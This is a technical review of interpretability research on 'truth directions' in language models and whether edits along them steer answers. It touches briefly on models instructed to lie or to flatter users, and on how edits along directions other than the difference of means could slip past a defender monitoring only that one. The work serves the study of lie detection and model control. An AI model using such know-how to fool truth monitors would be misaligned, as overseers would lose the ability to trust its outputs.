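Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third translation followed by "This statement is:". They took truth directions from other material, such as statements about cities. They added these directions to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted them if it was true.

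For each group of statements, they averaged the difference D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The normalised indirect effect of an edit on false statements is

NIE = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A value of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and a value of 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.45 for false ones after the edit, the effect is 1.05 / 1.4 = 0.75. For edits to true statements, the two groups swap places in the formula. The effect is an average over probabilities, so 0.75 does not mean that three-quarters of the labels changed.

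In this table, each cell gives the effect on false statements and then on true ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
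| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

A direction fitted on statements about cities cannot rely on Spanish vocabulary, so the results of 0.85 and 0.97 are strong evidence that the 13B model uses something common to both topics when it chooses a label. In the 70B model, truth directions shifted answers from TRUE to FALSE almost completely but were less effective at shifting them from FALSE to TRUE.

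The most accurate probes did not always produce the most effective edits. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of editing false statements along the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Why the difference of means worked better

The logistic-regression and difference-of-means probes classified Spanish translations about equally well, but edits based on them had very different effects in the 13B model. Nora Belrose's theoretical explanation, published on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, is that edits along the difference of means are optimal in the worst case.

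Researchers do not know how the later layers read truth from an activation. Suppose they compute some weighted sum, r · h, with unknown weights r. If that sum is more useful than a constant guess, it must be higher on average for true statements than for false ones. The gap between the two averages is

r · μ⁺ − r · μ⁻ = r · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

so this quantity must be positive. It is also exactly how much the sum rises when somebody adds the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, to an activation. The edit therefore pushes every useful reader of this kind towards "true". No other direction has that guarantee, because for any other direction there is some useful choice of r that the edit would leave unchanged or push the wrong way.

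The six-statement toy model from the discussion of probes shows how this can happen. There, the difference of means was (2, 0), while logistic regression found a direction close to (1, −1), which separates the statements perfectly. A later layer might compute x + 2y and treat a high value as a sign of truth, even though x + 2y is a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of 0.67 on the six statements. Adding (2, 0) would then raise that value by 2, while adding (1, −1) would lower it by 1.

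The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and it assumes that the later layers read the activation linearly. It also doesn't imply that the difference of means works best in every model. In the 70B model, logistic regression was slightly better at turning TRUE into FALSE with directions from the cities dataset.

The size of the edits may also account for part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that direction's probe, as the average true statement. When a probe is at an angle to the difference of means, this makes the vector shorter, in proportion to the cosine of the angle. In the toy model, the two edits have lengths of 2 and about 1.4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the angle can be much wider and the logistic-regression edit much smaller. Comparing edits of equal length would show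 how much the direction itself matters.

A follow-up post from EleutherAI explains that the difference of means is also worst-case optimal for erasing a concept. Projecting it out gives the true and false groups the same average, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on that dataset. In the toy model, projecting out (2, 0) leaves both groups with the same three values, 0, 2 and 4, while projecting out (1, −1) leaves a difference that a new probe could find. Ying and colleagues removed the directions of trained probes, which may be one reason they could keep finding more.

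### A control with an awkward result

The last row of the table shows a direction that Marks and Tegmark fitted on their set of likely and unlikely text, and that made a poor truth probe. Editing the 13B model's activations with the difference-of-means version of this direction still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, close to the 0.77 for the direction fitted on cities.

They suggest that this happened because true Spanish translations are also probable ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 on that dataset. An edit that makes a statement seem more probable could lead the model to label it TRUE, even if the edit did not change a representation of truth.

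Negated translations could separate these explanations, because truth and text likelihood have a correlation of −0.89 there. A truth direction should still push false statements towards TRUE, while a likely-text direction might push the label the other way. Marks and Tegmark report effects only for the plain translations. They also don't report effects for random directions of the same length, which would show how far any large disturbance moves the label. The truth directions from statements about cities and their negations still had larger effects than the likely-text direction in both models. The difference between these effects is a better measure of what truth adds than the full effect, and it is much smaller for FALSE-to-TRUE edits (0.85 against 0.70 in the 13B model) than for TRUE-to-FALSE edits (0.97 against 0.54).

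### Steering what a model writes

Labelling a statement is a narrow task, and most people use language models to write answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited the outputs of attention heads while a model wrote its replies to TruthfulQA. They fitted a linear probe to each head in LLaMA-7B, using questions paired with true or false answers. Many heads carried no usable signal, while the best gave 83.3% accuracy. They then chose the most accurate heads (48 in their main setting) and replaced each one's output x with

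x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, usually the difference of means, and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. An α of 15 shifts each output by 15 standard deviations. The shift was applied at every new token until the answer was complete.

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers as true or false and as informative or not. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions, this score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

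The combined score is needed because a model could make every answer true by replying "I have no comment". Stronger edits produced more of these replies, so the combined score first rose and then fell as α increased. On Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

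Li and colleagues did run a random-direction control, on LLaMA-7B. They tuned the strength separately for each direction:

| Direction | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 45.1% |

Almost none of the gain therefore comes from disturbing the heads at random. The difference of means again works much better than the probe's weights.

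The practical advantage over prompting is less clear. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's combined score to 49.5%, while the edit raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%. In the same comparison, the edit raised the share of true written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on how the model ranks the given answers, only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. Some of the improvement in written answers may therefore reflect more cautious writing.

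Directions from TruthfulQA also helped on other multiple-choice tests without retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

### Edits that work in both directions

If a direction controls truthfulness, reversing it should make a model less truthful. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) tested this in *TruthX*. Their method trains a small network to split each activation into two shorter lists of numbers, one intended to capture truthfulness and the other to capture meaning, and to rebuild the activation from both. Training makes the truthfulness lists of true answers more similar to each other and less similar to those of false answers.

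The editing direction δ is the difference of means within the truthfulness part. The network rebuilds the activation x twice, once with δ added and once with δ subtracted. The difference between the two results is Δ, and the model continues with x + αΔ. The edit can therefore vary between activations, unlike the fixed vectors of Li and colleagues. In the main setting, the method edits the ten attention or feed-forward outputs, out of 64 in a 32-layer model, where it best distinguishes true from false.

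For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA were:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Towards truth | 54.2% |
| Away from truth | 15.5% |
| Random direction in the truthfulness part | 35.0% |
| Random direction at right angles to δ | 34.9% |

In free-text answers, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 31.9% to 65.5% with the positive edit and fell to 7.7% with the negative one. When the model was asked what type of animal it was, its answer was a human without any edit, a computer program after the positive edit, and a dragon after the negative edit. The negative edit thus produced fluent but false sentences, which would be unlikely if it had merely damaged the model.

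Zhang and colleagues' editor improved results on TruthfulQA much more than on other benchmarks. The same editor raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 54.9% to 59.6% and left accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged at 66.8%. They trained and tested it on separate TruthfulQA questions, but the editor could still have learned features specific to that benchmark, such as the way its reference answers correct a misconception.

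Editing activations to improve factual accuracy can also make a model worse at following a document in its prompt when it should rely on that document rather than its own memory. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* reports that interventions against one of these kinds of error often worsen the other, and it proposes editing a subspace of the activations that both kinds share.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate editor for each of 13 models. The combined free-text score rose in all of them, by about 20 points on average. The gain ranged from 34 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2 in ChatGLM3-6B. Mistral's second instruction-tuned 7B model gained 25 points, and Baichuan2-7B-Chat gained 4.

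They also tried each editor on other models with activations of the same length. An editor trained on Llama-2-7B raised multiple-choice accuracy from 34.6% to 45.7% on that model's chat version, and from 36.1% to 46.3% on Vicuna v1.5, which also descends from Llama-2. Accuracy nearly always fell when the editor came from an unrelated model. An editor from a Mistral model cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy to 9.3%.

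An editor from the first generation of Llama also failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, lowering its accuracy to 22.9%. A shared developer and a similar design are therefore not enough for an edit to transfer, probably because each pretraining run starts from different random weights, so the same position in the activations has no common meaning across runs. Fine-tuning changes those meanings only slightly. Whether an edit prepared on a public model works on another model therefore probably depends on whether both descend from the same pretrained weights.

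### Several directions for one answer

Later work tried alternatives to a single fixed direction. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a separate model to produce a correction vector for each question, and reports more truthful answers, including in unfamiliar domains. Yu and colleagues kept fixed vectors but looked for several that work independently.

They call the result a truth cone. It contains every vector of the form

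λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors v are at right angles to one another and at least one λ is positive. To find them, the researchers adjusted the vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve a target. The target had three parts. Adding a vector should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, projecting it out should make the model answer "No" to a true one, and replies to ordinary instructions should stay the same.

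The statements were about cities, chemical elements and animals. The researchers allowed only "Yes" and "No" as outputs, then drew random combinations from each cone and recorded how often an edit changed a truthful answer to an untruthful one.

| Model | One direction | Three-dimensional cone | Five-dimensional cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
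| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, at least five separate directions can control the answer. Only one vector in each Gemma-2-9B cone overlapped at all with the difference of means, with a cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.23. A defender who monitors only the difference of means could therefore miss an edit along the other directions.

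It is less certain that these directions represent truth. The researchers added the vectors to activations for false statements to get "Yes" and projected them out of activations for true statements to get "No". A direction that only made the model more likely to agree would produce both results. Some unrestricted outputs were "Sí" or "Nein", so the effect is not limited to two English tokens, but a general tendency to agree would also carry over to other languages. Asking the model whether a statement is false would be a better test, because a truth direction and an agreement direction would then push it toward opposite answers.

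This objection applies less to the earlier LLaMA-2 experiments, because their directions came from plain statements with no question attached, and the edit came before the request for a label in the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also found that projecting out their directions barely changed the models' output probabilities on 200 ordinary instructions. However, they had trained the directions to have this property and discarded any that exceeded a limit on the change, so the result shows only that such directions exist. It doesn't show that removing truth directions is harmless in general. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

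### Small gains on newer Gemma and Llama models

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues returned to free-text answers in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (June 2026). Their method multiplies each activation by a large random matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, adds a difference of means in this larger space and then maps the activation back. It can use differences in how widely true and false examples spread, even if their averages are similar.

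On TruthfulQA, the combined score rose from 34.9% to 39.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 38.5% to 42.7% in Gemma-2-2B. The share of true answers rose from 45% to 57.5% in Llama but fell from 70% to 67.5% in Gemma, so Gemma's combined score rose because its answers were more informative.

These are weak results to build on. The researchers split 81 questions between finding the direction and testing it, so the test had about 40 questions and a single answer changes the score by about 2.5 percentage points. They also tried eleven strengths and reported the best. Their random matrix is part of the method, not a random-direction control. The gains are still larger than the few-per-cent shifts in answer odds that Ying and colleagues obtained with general and domain-specific directions in Llama 8B, though the two measures are not comparable.

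### The choice between answering and abstaining

A model can also avoid a false answer by answering that it doesn't know. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

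Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for every possible token. The researchers computed

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases, so the margin is a better indicator of behaviour than a probe's score would be.

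To find which parts of the model promote answering or abstaining, researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each layer's small network. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing every gate to open and then while pushing every gate to close. Components whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promote abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components. The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers.

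Multiplying the output of these components by up to three changed the models' choices in the expected direction in all ten models.

| Components amplified | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Those that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Those that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each edit reduced either unnecessary abstention or answers to unanswerable questions, and increased the other by about the same amount. The edits changed how often the models answered without making them better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Multiplying the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but even multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

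Removing the answer-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it might have been expected to make the models abstain more often. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, lowering its AUROC by 0.17 on average. When Nguyen and colleagues instead removed random sets of other components, the AUROC fell by about 0.07 across 20 sets of the same size. The answer-promoting components therefore also help the model distinguish the two kinds of question.

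These edits scale whole components and do not move an activation along a truth direction. The experiment also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. The experiment shows that, in all five families, researchers can change whether a model commits to an answer, which is different from changing whether the answer is true.

### Evidence by model family

These studies compared a truth edit with edits along random directions only in the Llama family, and only Li and colleagues report that comparison for free text.

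| Family | Models edited | Outcome measured | Random control reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | TRUE or FALSE label | No | Marks and Tegmark |
| Llama | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | Free text and multiple choice | Yes, on LLaMA-7B | Li and colleagues |
| Llama | Six models from the first two generations | Free text and multiple choice | Yes, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for multiple choice | Zhang and colleagues |
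| Llama | Llama-3-8B | Free text | No | Pham and colleagues |
| Mistral, Baichuan, ChatGLM | Seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters | Free text and multiple choice | No | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Forced yes or no | No | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Forced yes or no | No | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-2B | Free text | No | Pham and colleagues |
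| Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi | Ten models, 3B to 14B | Margin between answering and abstaining | Random components, for removal | Nguyen and colleagues |

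## Why a readable signal may not control the answer

Marks and Tegmark's edits moved LLaMA-2's labels most of the way from one answer to the other, so a direction used to read truth can also control what a model says. But reading truth accurately from a direction does not guarantee that the direction controls the answer, and a short calculation shows why.

### Two different slopes

Suppose a model has to answer TRUE or FALSE. Let m be its raw score for TRUE minus its raw score for FALSE, so that it answers TRUE when m is positive. The value of m depends on the activation h at some middle layer, through all the layers that follow. For small changes in h this dependence is close to a straight line, with one slope for each number in the activation. Call the list of slopes u. A linear probe has its own list, the weights w. If somebody adds αd to the activation, then

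change in the probe's score = α (w · d)

change in m ≈ α (u · d)

A probe is trained only on activations and labels, not on the slopes u, so it can rank every statement correctly whatever the value of u · d, even when d is the probe's own direction. If d has length 1, u · d equals the length of u times the cosine of the angle between u and d. An edit along d has the largest possible effect for its size when that angle is 0° and no effect when it is 90°. Beyond 90°, the edit pushes the answer the wrong way.

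In a toy model, each activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 if the user endorsed the statement and −1 if the user rejected it. The model's answer always matches the user's view, so m equals the second number and u = (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

| Statement | Activation | Probe score | m | Answer |
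|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, endorsed | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | TRUE |
| True, rejected | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | FALSE |
| False, endorsed | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | TRUE |
| False, rejected | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | FALSE |

Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the last statement changes it to (1, −1) and raises the probe's score from −1 to 1. But m stays at −1 whatever the value of α, so the model still answers FALSE.

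Even in a model that always answers correctly, a probe can read truth perfectly along a direction that doesn't control the answer. Suppose users endorse only true statements, so that only the first and last rows occur. The weights (1, 0) still give a perfect probe, but adding that direction to the activation has no effect on the answer. The weights (1, 1) also give a perfect probe, and adding that direction raises m. The weights (2, −1) give a third perfect probe, but adding that direction to the false statement's activation, (−1, −1), gives (1, −2). This raises the probe's score from −1 to 4 while pushing the model's answer further toward FALSE.

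The difference of means is safer here. With only those two rows, it is (2, 2), and adding it to the false statement's activation gives the true statement's activation. Belrose's guarantee applies because m is higher on average for true statements. With all four rows, m averages zero for both true and false statements, so the guarantee no longer applies. The difference of means is then (2, 0), and adding it does not change the answer. This can happen in a model that flatters its user or follows an instruction to lie.

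Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is always the better way to fit a direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detecting the behaviour and the difference of means was better for steering it. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, which they attribute partly to the data.

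### When one direction can do both jobs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how a direction for measuring a concept relates to a direction for changing it. Their theory covers the last step of the computation, where the model combines its final activation h with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary:

P(word) ∝ exp(h · γ(word))

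The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If this difference is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man) and to the differences for all other such pairs, their shared direction g measures gender. Unlike a fitted probe, g does not include correlated concepts. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe fitted for gender could learn to use signs of French.

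The direction for changing gender, v, has to meet a further condition. It must raise the odds of the female word without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues prove that this requires

v · g(gender) > 0 and v · g(language) = 0

with the second condition repeated for every other independent concept. Suppose that g(gender) is (1, 0) and g(language) is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds for gender by 1, but it also raises those for French by 1. The clean edit is (1, −1), which raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. The best measuring direction and the clean edit are 45° apart.

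Park and colleagues match the two by changing how they measure angles. They look for a matrix M under which independent concepts are at right angles, meaning g(gender)ᵀ M g(language) = 0. If enough independent concepts exist to span the space, v = M g up to scale. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). For a real model, they take M to be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This assumes that a randomly chosen word's language does little to predict its gender. They acknowledge that other choices of M would also satisfy their conditions. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found such directions for various concepts and used them to build probes and steering vectors.

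*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles in this work appear almost everywhere, even between concepts that should not be independent. If so, they are weak evidence that M captures meaning. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats independent concepts as an ideal case in which steering would have no side effects.

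This theory is an awkward fit for truth because it covers concepts whose value is visible in the next word, as gender is in "queen". When a model answers TRUE or FALSE, the visible concept is the choice between those two words, and a lying model does not choose according to the facts. Truth probes also usually read middle layers, where the path to the output is more than a single multiplication.

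The theory shows that the angles between word directions can change while all the model's probabilities stay the same, which matters for any study that compares angles. This can happen when every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the final activations are adjusted to compensate. In the example, such a matrix can turn (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), widening the angle from 45° to 90°. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to treat either angle as the real one. The product u · d stays the same because the changes to the slopes and the edit cancel out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) builds on this kind of ambiguity and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent.

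### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) estimated both w · d and u · d for thousands of directions in Gemma-2-9B. They took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary here had 16,384 features. Feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the text.

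They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, gave it factual statements and recorded its activation at layer 20, just before it answered True or False. Their probe used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which is how heavily the probe weights a feature, and separately by the average size of the slope of m with respect to fᵢ.

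The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. An overlap of about 12% is low but far above chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100.

To find out which features affect the answer, the researchers removed groups of them by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. The model still answered True or False every time, so the edits did not simply break it. With groups of 16 features, the averages over five runs were:

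| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest effect on m | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

In the main experiment, removing 54 shared features flipped 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

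Removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy on 800 statements from 40% to 33%. It turned 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered True to 710 statements, leaving few False answers to flip. But True answers also flipped at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for False answers. Removing these features makes the model less likely to answer True, whether or not the statement is true.

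The truth direction does affect the model's answers, although the paper's title suggests that it has no causal role. When Tiwari and colleagues projected the whole direction out of the activation, 18.1% of answers flipped. Their finding is about which features produce this effect. A large weight is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. Feature i adds fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score, which is zero whenever the feature is off. The 16 features in the fourth row of the table were chosen with activity taken into account, and they affected the answers almost as much as the whole direction did. They also changed the probe's score the most, so the score and the answers can change together when researchers choose the features well.

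### Recognising invented places

In the toy example, several directions read truth perfectly, but only some of them changed the answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a related signal, which separates questions about real things from questions about invented ones. They asked Gemma 2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" along with matched questions about real entities. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

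The difference of means between the groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. The researchers then built two more directions from the vectors that the model uses to score words. The detection direction, which also separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, runs from typical openings of confident answers, such as "The" and "Paris", to those of cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction runs from words such as "The" and "Yes" to words such as "No" and "cannot". The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the detection direction, an angle of about 83°, and −0.06 with the difference of means.

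In three other models (Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen 2.5-1.5B), the cosine between the detection and refusal directions was also between 0.12 and 0.20. In Gemma 2-2B, it was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that pretraining sets the geometry.

A simpler explanation is that much of the 0.12 cosine could come from the researchers' choice of words. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions, "The" is on the opposite side of both, and "It" is on the promoted side of one and the opposite side of the other. These shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11 if all the word vectors had equal length and were at right angles, though real word vectors are not arranged so neatly.

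The angle did not predict how a model behaved or whether it could be steered. Llama refused every question about an invented entity, Qwen refused 40% of them, and the two Gemma models mostly made up answers, though their angles were similar. The researchers also studied a behaviour that is easy to control, whether Gemma puts a code fence around JSON data. A single direction both detected the fence and, when added at sufficient strength, removed it from every reply, which none of 100 random directions did. Yet a fence detector built from the difference of means was nearly at right angles to the direction that worked, just as it was for invented entities.

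Galeone and colleagues conclude that a whole class of directions can detect a signal, so no single angle can represent detection. Tiwari and colleagues found the same problem with logistic regression. Changing the penalty on large weights could replace almost all of the 30 features the probe weighted most, while its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. In Galeone and colleagues' two cases, the better clue was whether the steering direction could also detect. For code fences, it detected almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

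Adding the detection direction itself reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing the model to refuse any of the 50 real questions, so "failed control" is also too strong a description of the results. The researchers then rotated this direction 15° towards refusal and tried it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as "the Treaty of Valmora", and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. That test compared the rotated direction only with the unedited model, so it doesn't show whether the rotation itself helped. In a smaller trial, the original direction produced 17 refusals out of 20 and the rotated one produced 18.

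### Medical errors that steering did not correct

An edit can also change many answers without making them more accurate. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Liu calls such an error overthinking if the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

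A probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This signal was weak, because always guessing the more common kind of error would have given 66.7%, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors. Overthinking responses were easier to distinguish from correct ones, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions while the model answered 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the main setting, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along the direction common to all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B also showed no reliable gain in any of nine settings.

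In the conditions that Liu examined in detail, the edits changed between 38% and 56% of answers, but the two kinds of steering whose changes Liu broke down spoiled at least twice as many answers as they corrected. They also shifted the model towards one of the answer letters. Correcting these answers may be harder than correcting a TRUE or FALSE label, which only requires reversing a choice between two words. A direction from "incorrect" to "correct" does not specify which of several treatments is right for a particular patient.

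Timing may be another obstacle, because steering has to act before the model makes a mistake, and the probe at the last token reads the signal only afterward. At the end of the prompt, before the model had started to answer, a probe for overthinking was right only 54.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model writes its response.

Liu also found that the direction for overthinking overlapped heavily with the general difference between correct and incorrect responses. Projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas projecting out random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the signal is entangled with computations the model needs for the task, but accepts that the direction might itself be necessary for correct reasoning. Either explanation would make the direction a bad target for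 a fixed edit.

The readable signal could still be used to filter answers without changing the model's internal state. When Liu used a probe for correctness to withhold the 40% of answers with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts reached 72.7% on all the questions, but used ten times as much compute.

### A scholar of 1500

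In November 2026, Ghosh asked models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The persona is a good test because it should lead a model to affirm claims it otherwise rejects. Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models called between 3% and 6% of the period's false beliefs true without the persona, and between 41% and 89% with it.

The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true under the persona. To test whether this shift changed the answers, Ghosh removed the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of false beliefs called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%.

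Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

The persona therefore seems to affect the probe's reading and the answer through largely separate mechanisms, which would explain how the two can change together without one causing the other. Ghosh attributes the answers to some other feature at the answer position but does not identify it, and is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines the separate question of whether a persona changes what a model believes.

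### What a failed edit leaves open

All these experiments tested particular edits, so a model may still use the signal even if an edit failed. The slopes u differ between layers, tokens and prompts, and Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. Researchers who steer only at the layer where their probe detects the signal best may miss the effect.

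*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) gives a clear example of a linear edit that understates a site's importance. The paper studied a tiny model, with 25.7 million parameters, that had to infer causes from observations. In some problems the correlation in the data pointed the opposite way from the causal effect, and the model followed the correlation even though its activations contained the causal structure. Xun replaced the activations at the evidence tokens with those from a run in which the misleading evidence was blanked out. On average, this reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour caused by blanking the evidence.

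Adding a direction at the same place did much less than copying activations. The model's pull towards the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, still well above the target of 0.08 that Xun had set in advance. This test alone would have made the place seem far less important than it was. But copying activations moves everything stored at those tokens, so the experiment shows that the place matters without showing that the signal read by a probe is the reason.

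Liu's study deals with this reply more thoroughly than the other studies in larger models. It varied the layer, the strength and the method of finding the direction, and edited up to five layers or five directions at a time. An equivalence test on the main setting ruled out a change of more than 2.5 points either way. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Liu argues that the 29 results are much stronger together than separately, since each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of that size. However, the tests use the same questions and closely related directions, so their results are not independent.

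Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations. The edits raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This modest gain suggests that a more flexible edit can make some use of the information. The study's negative result therefore applies specifically to fixed linear steering.

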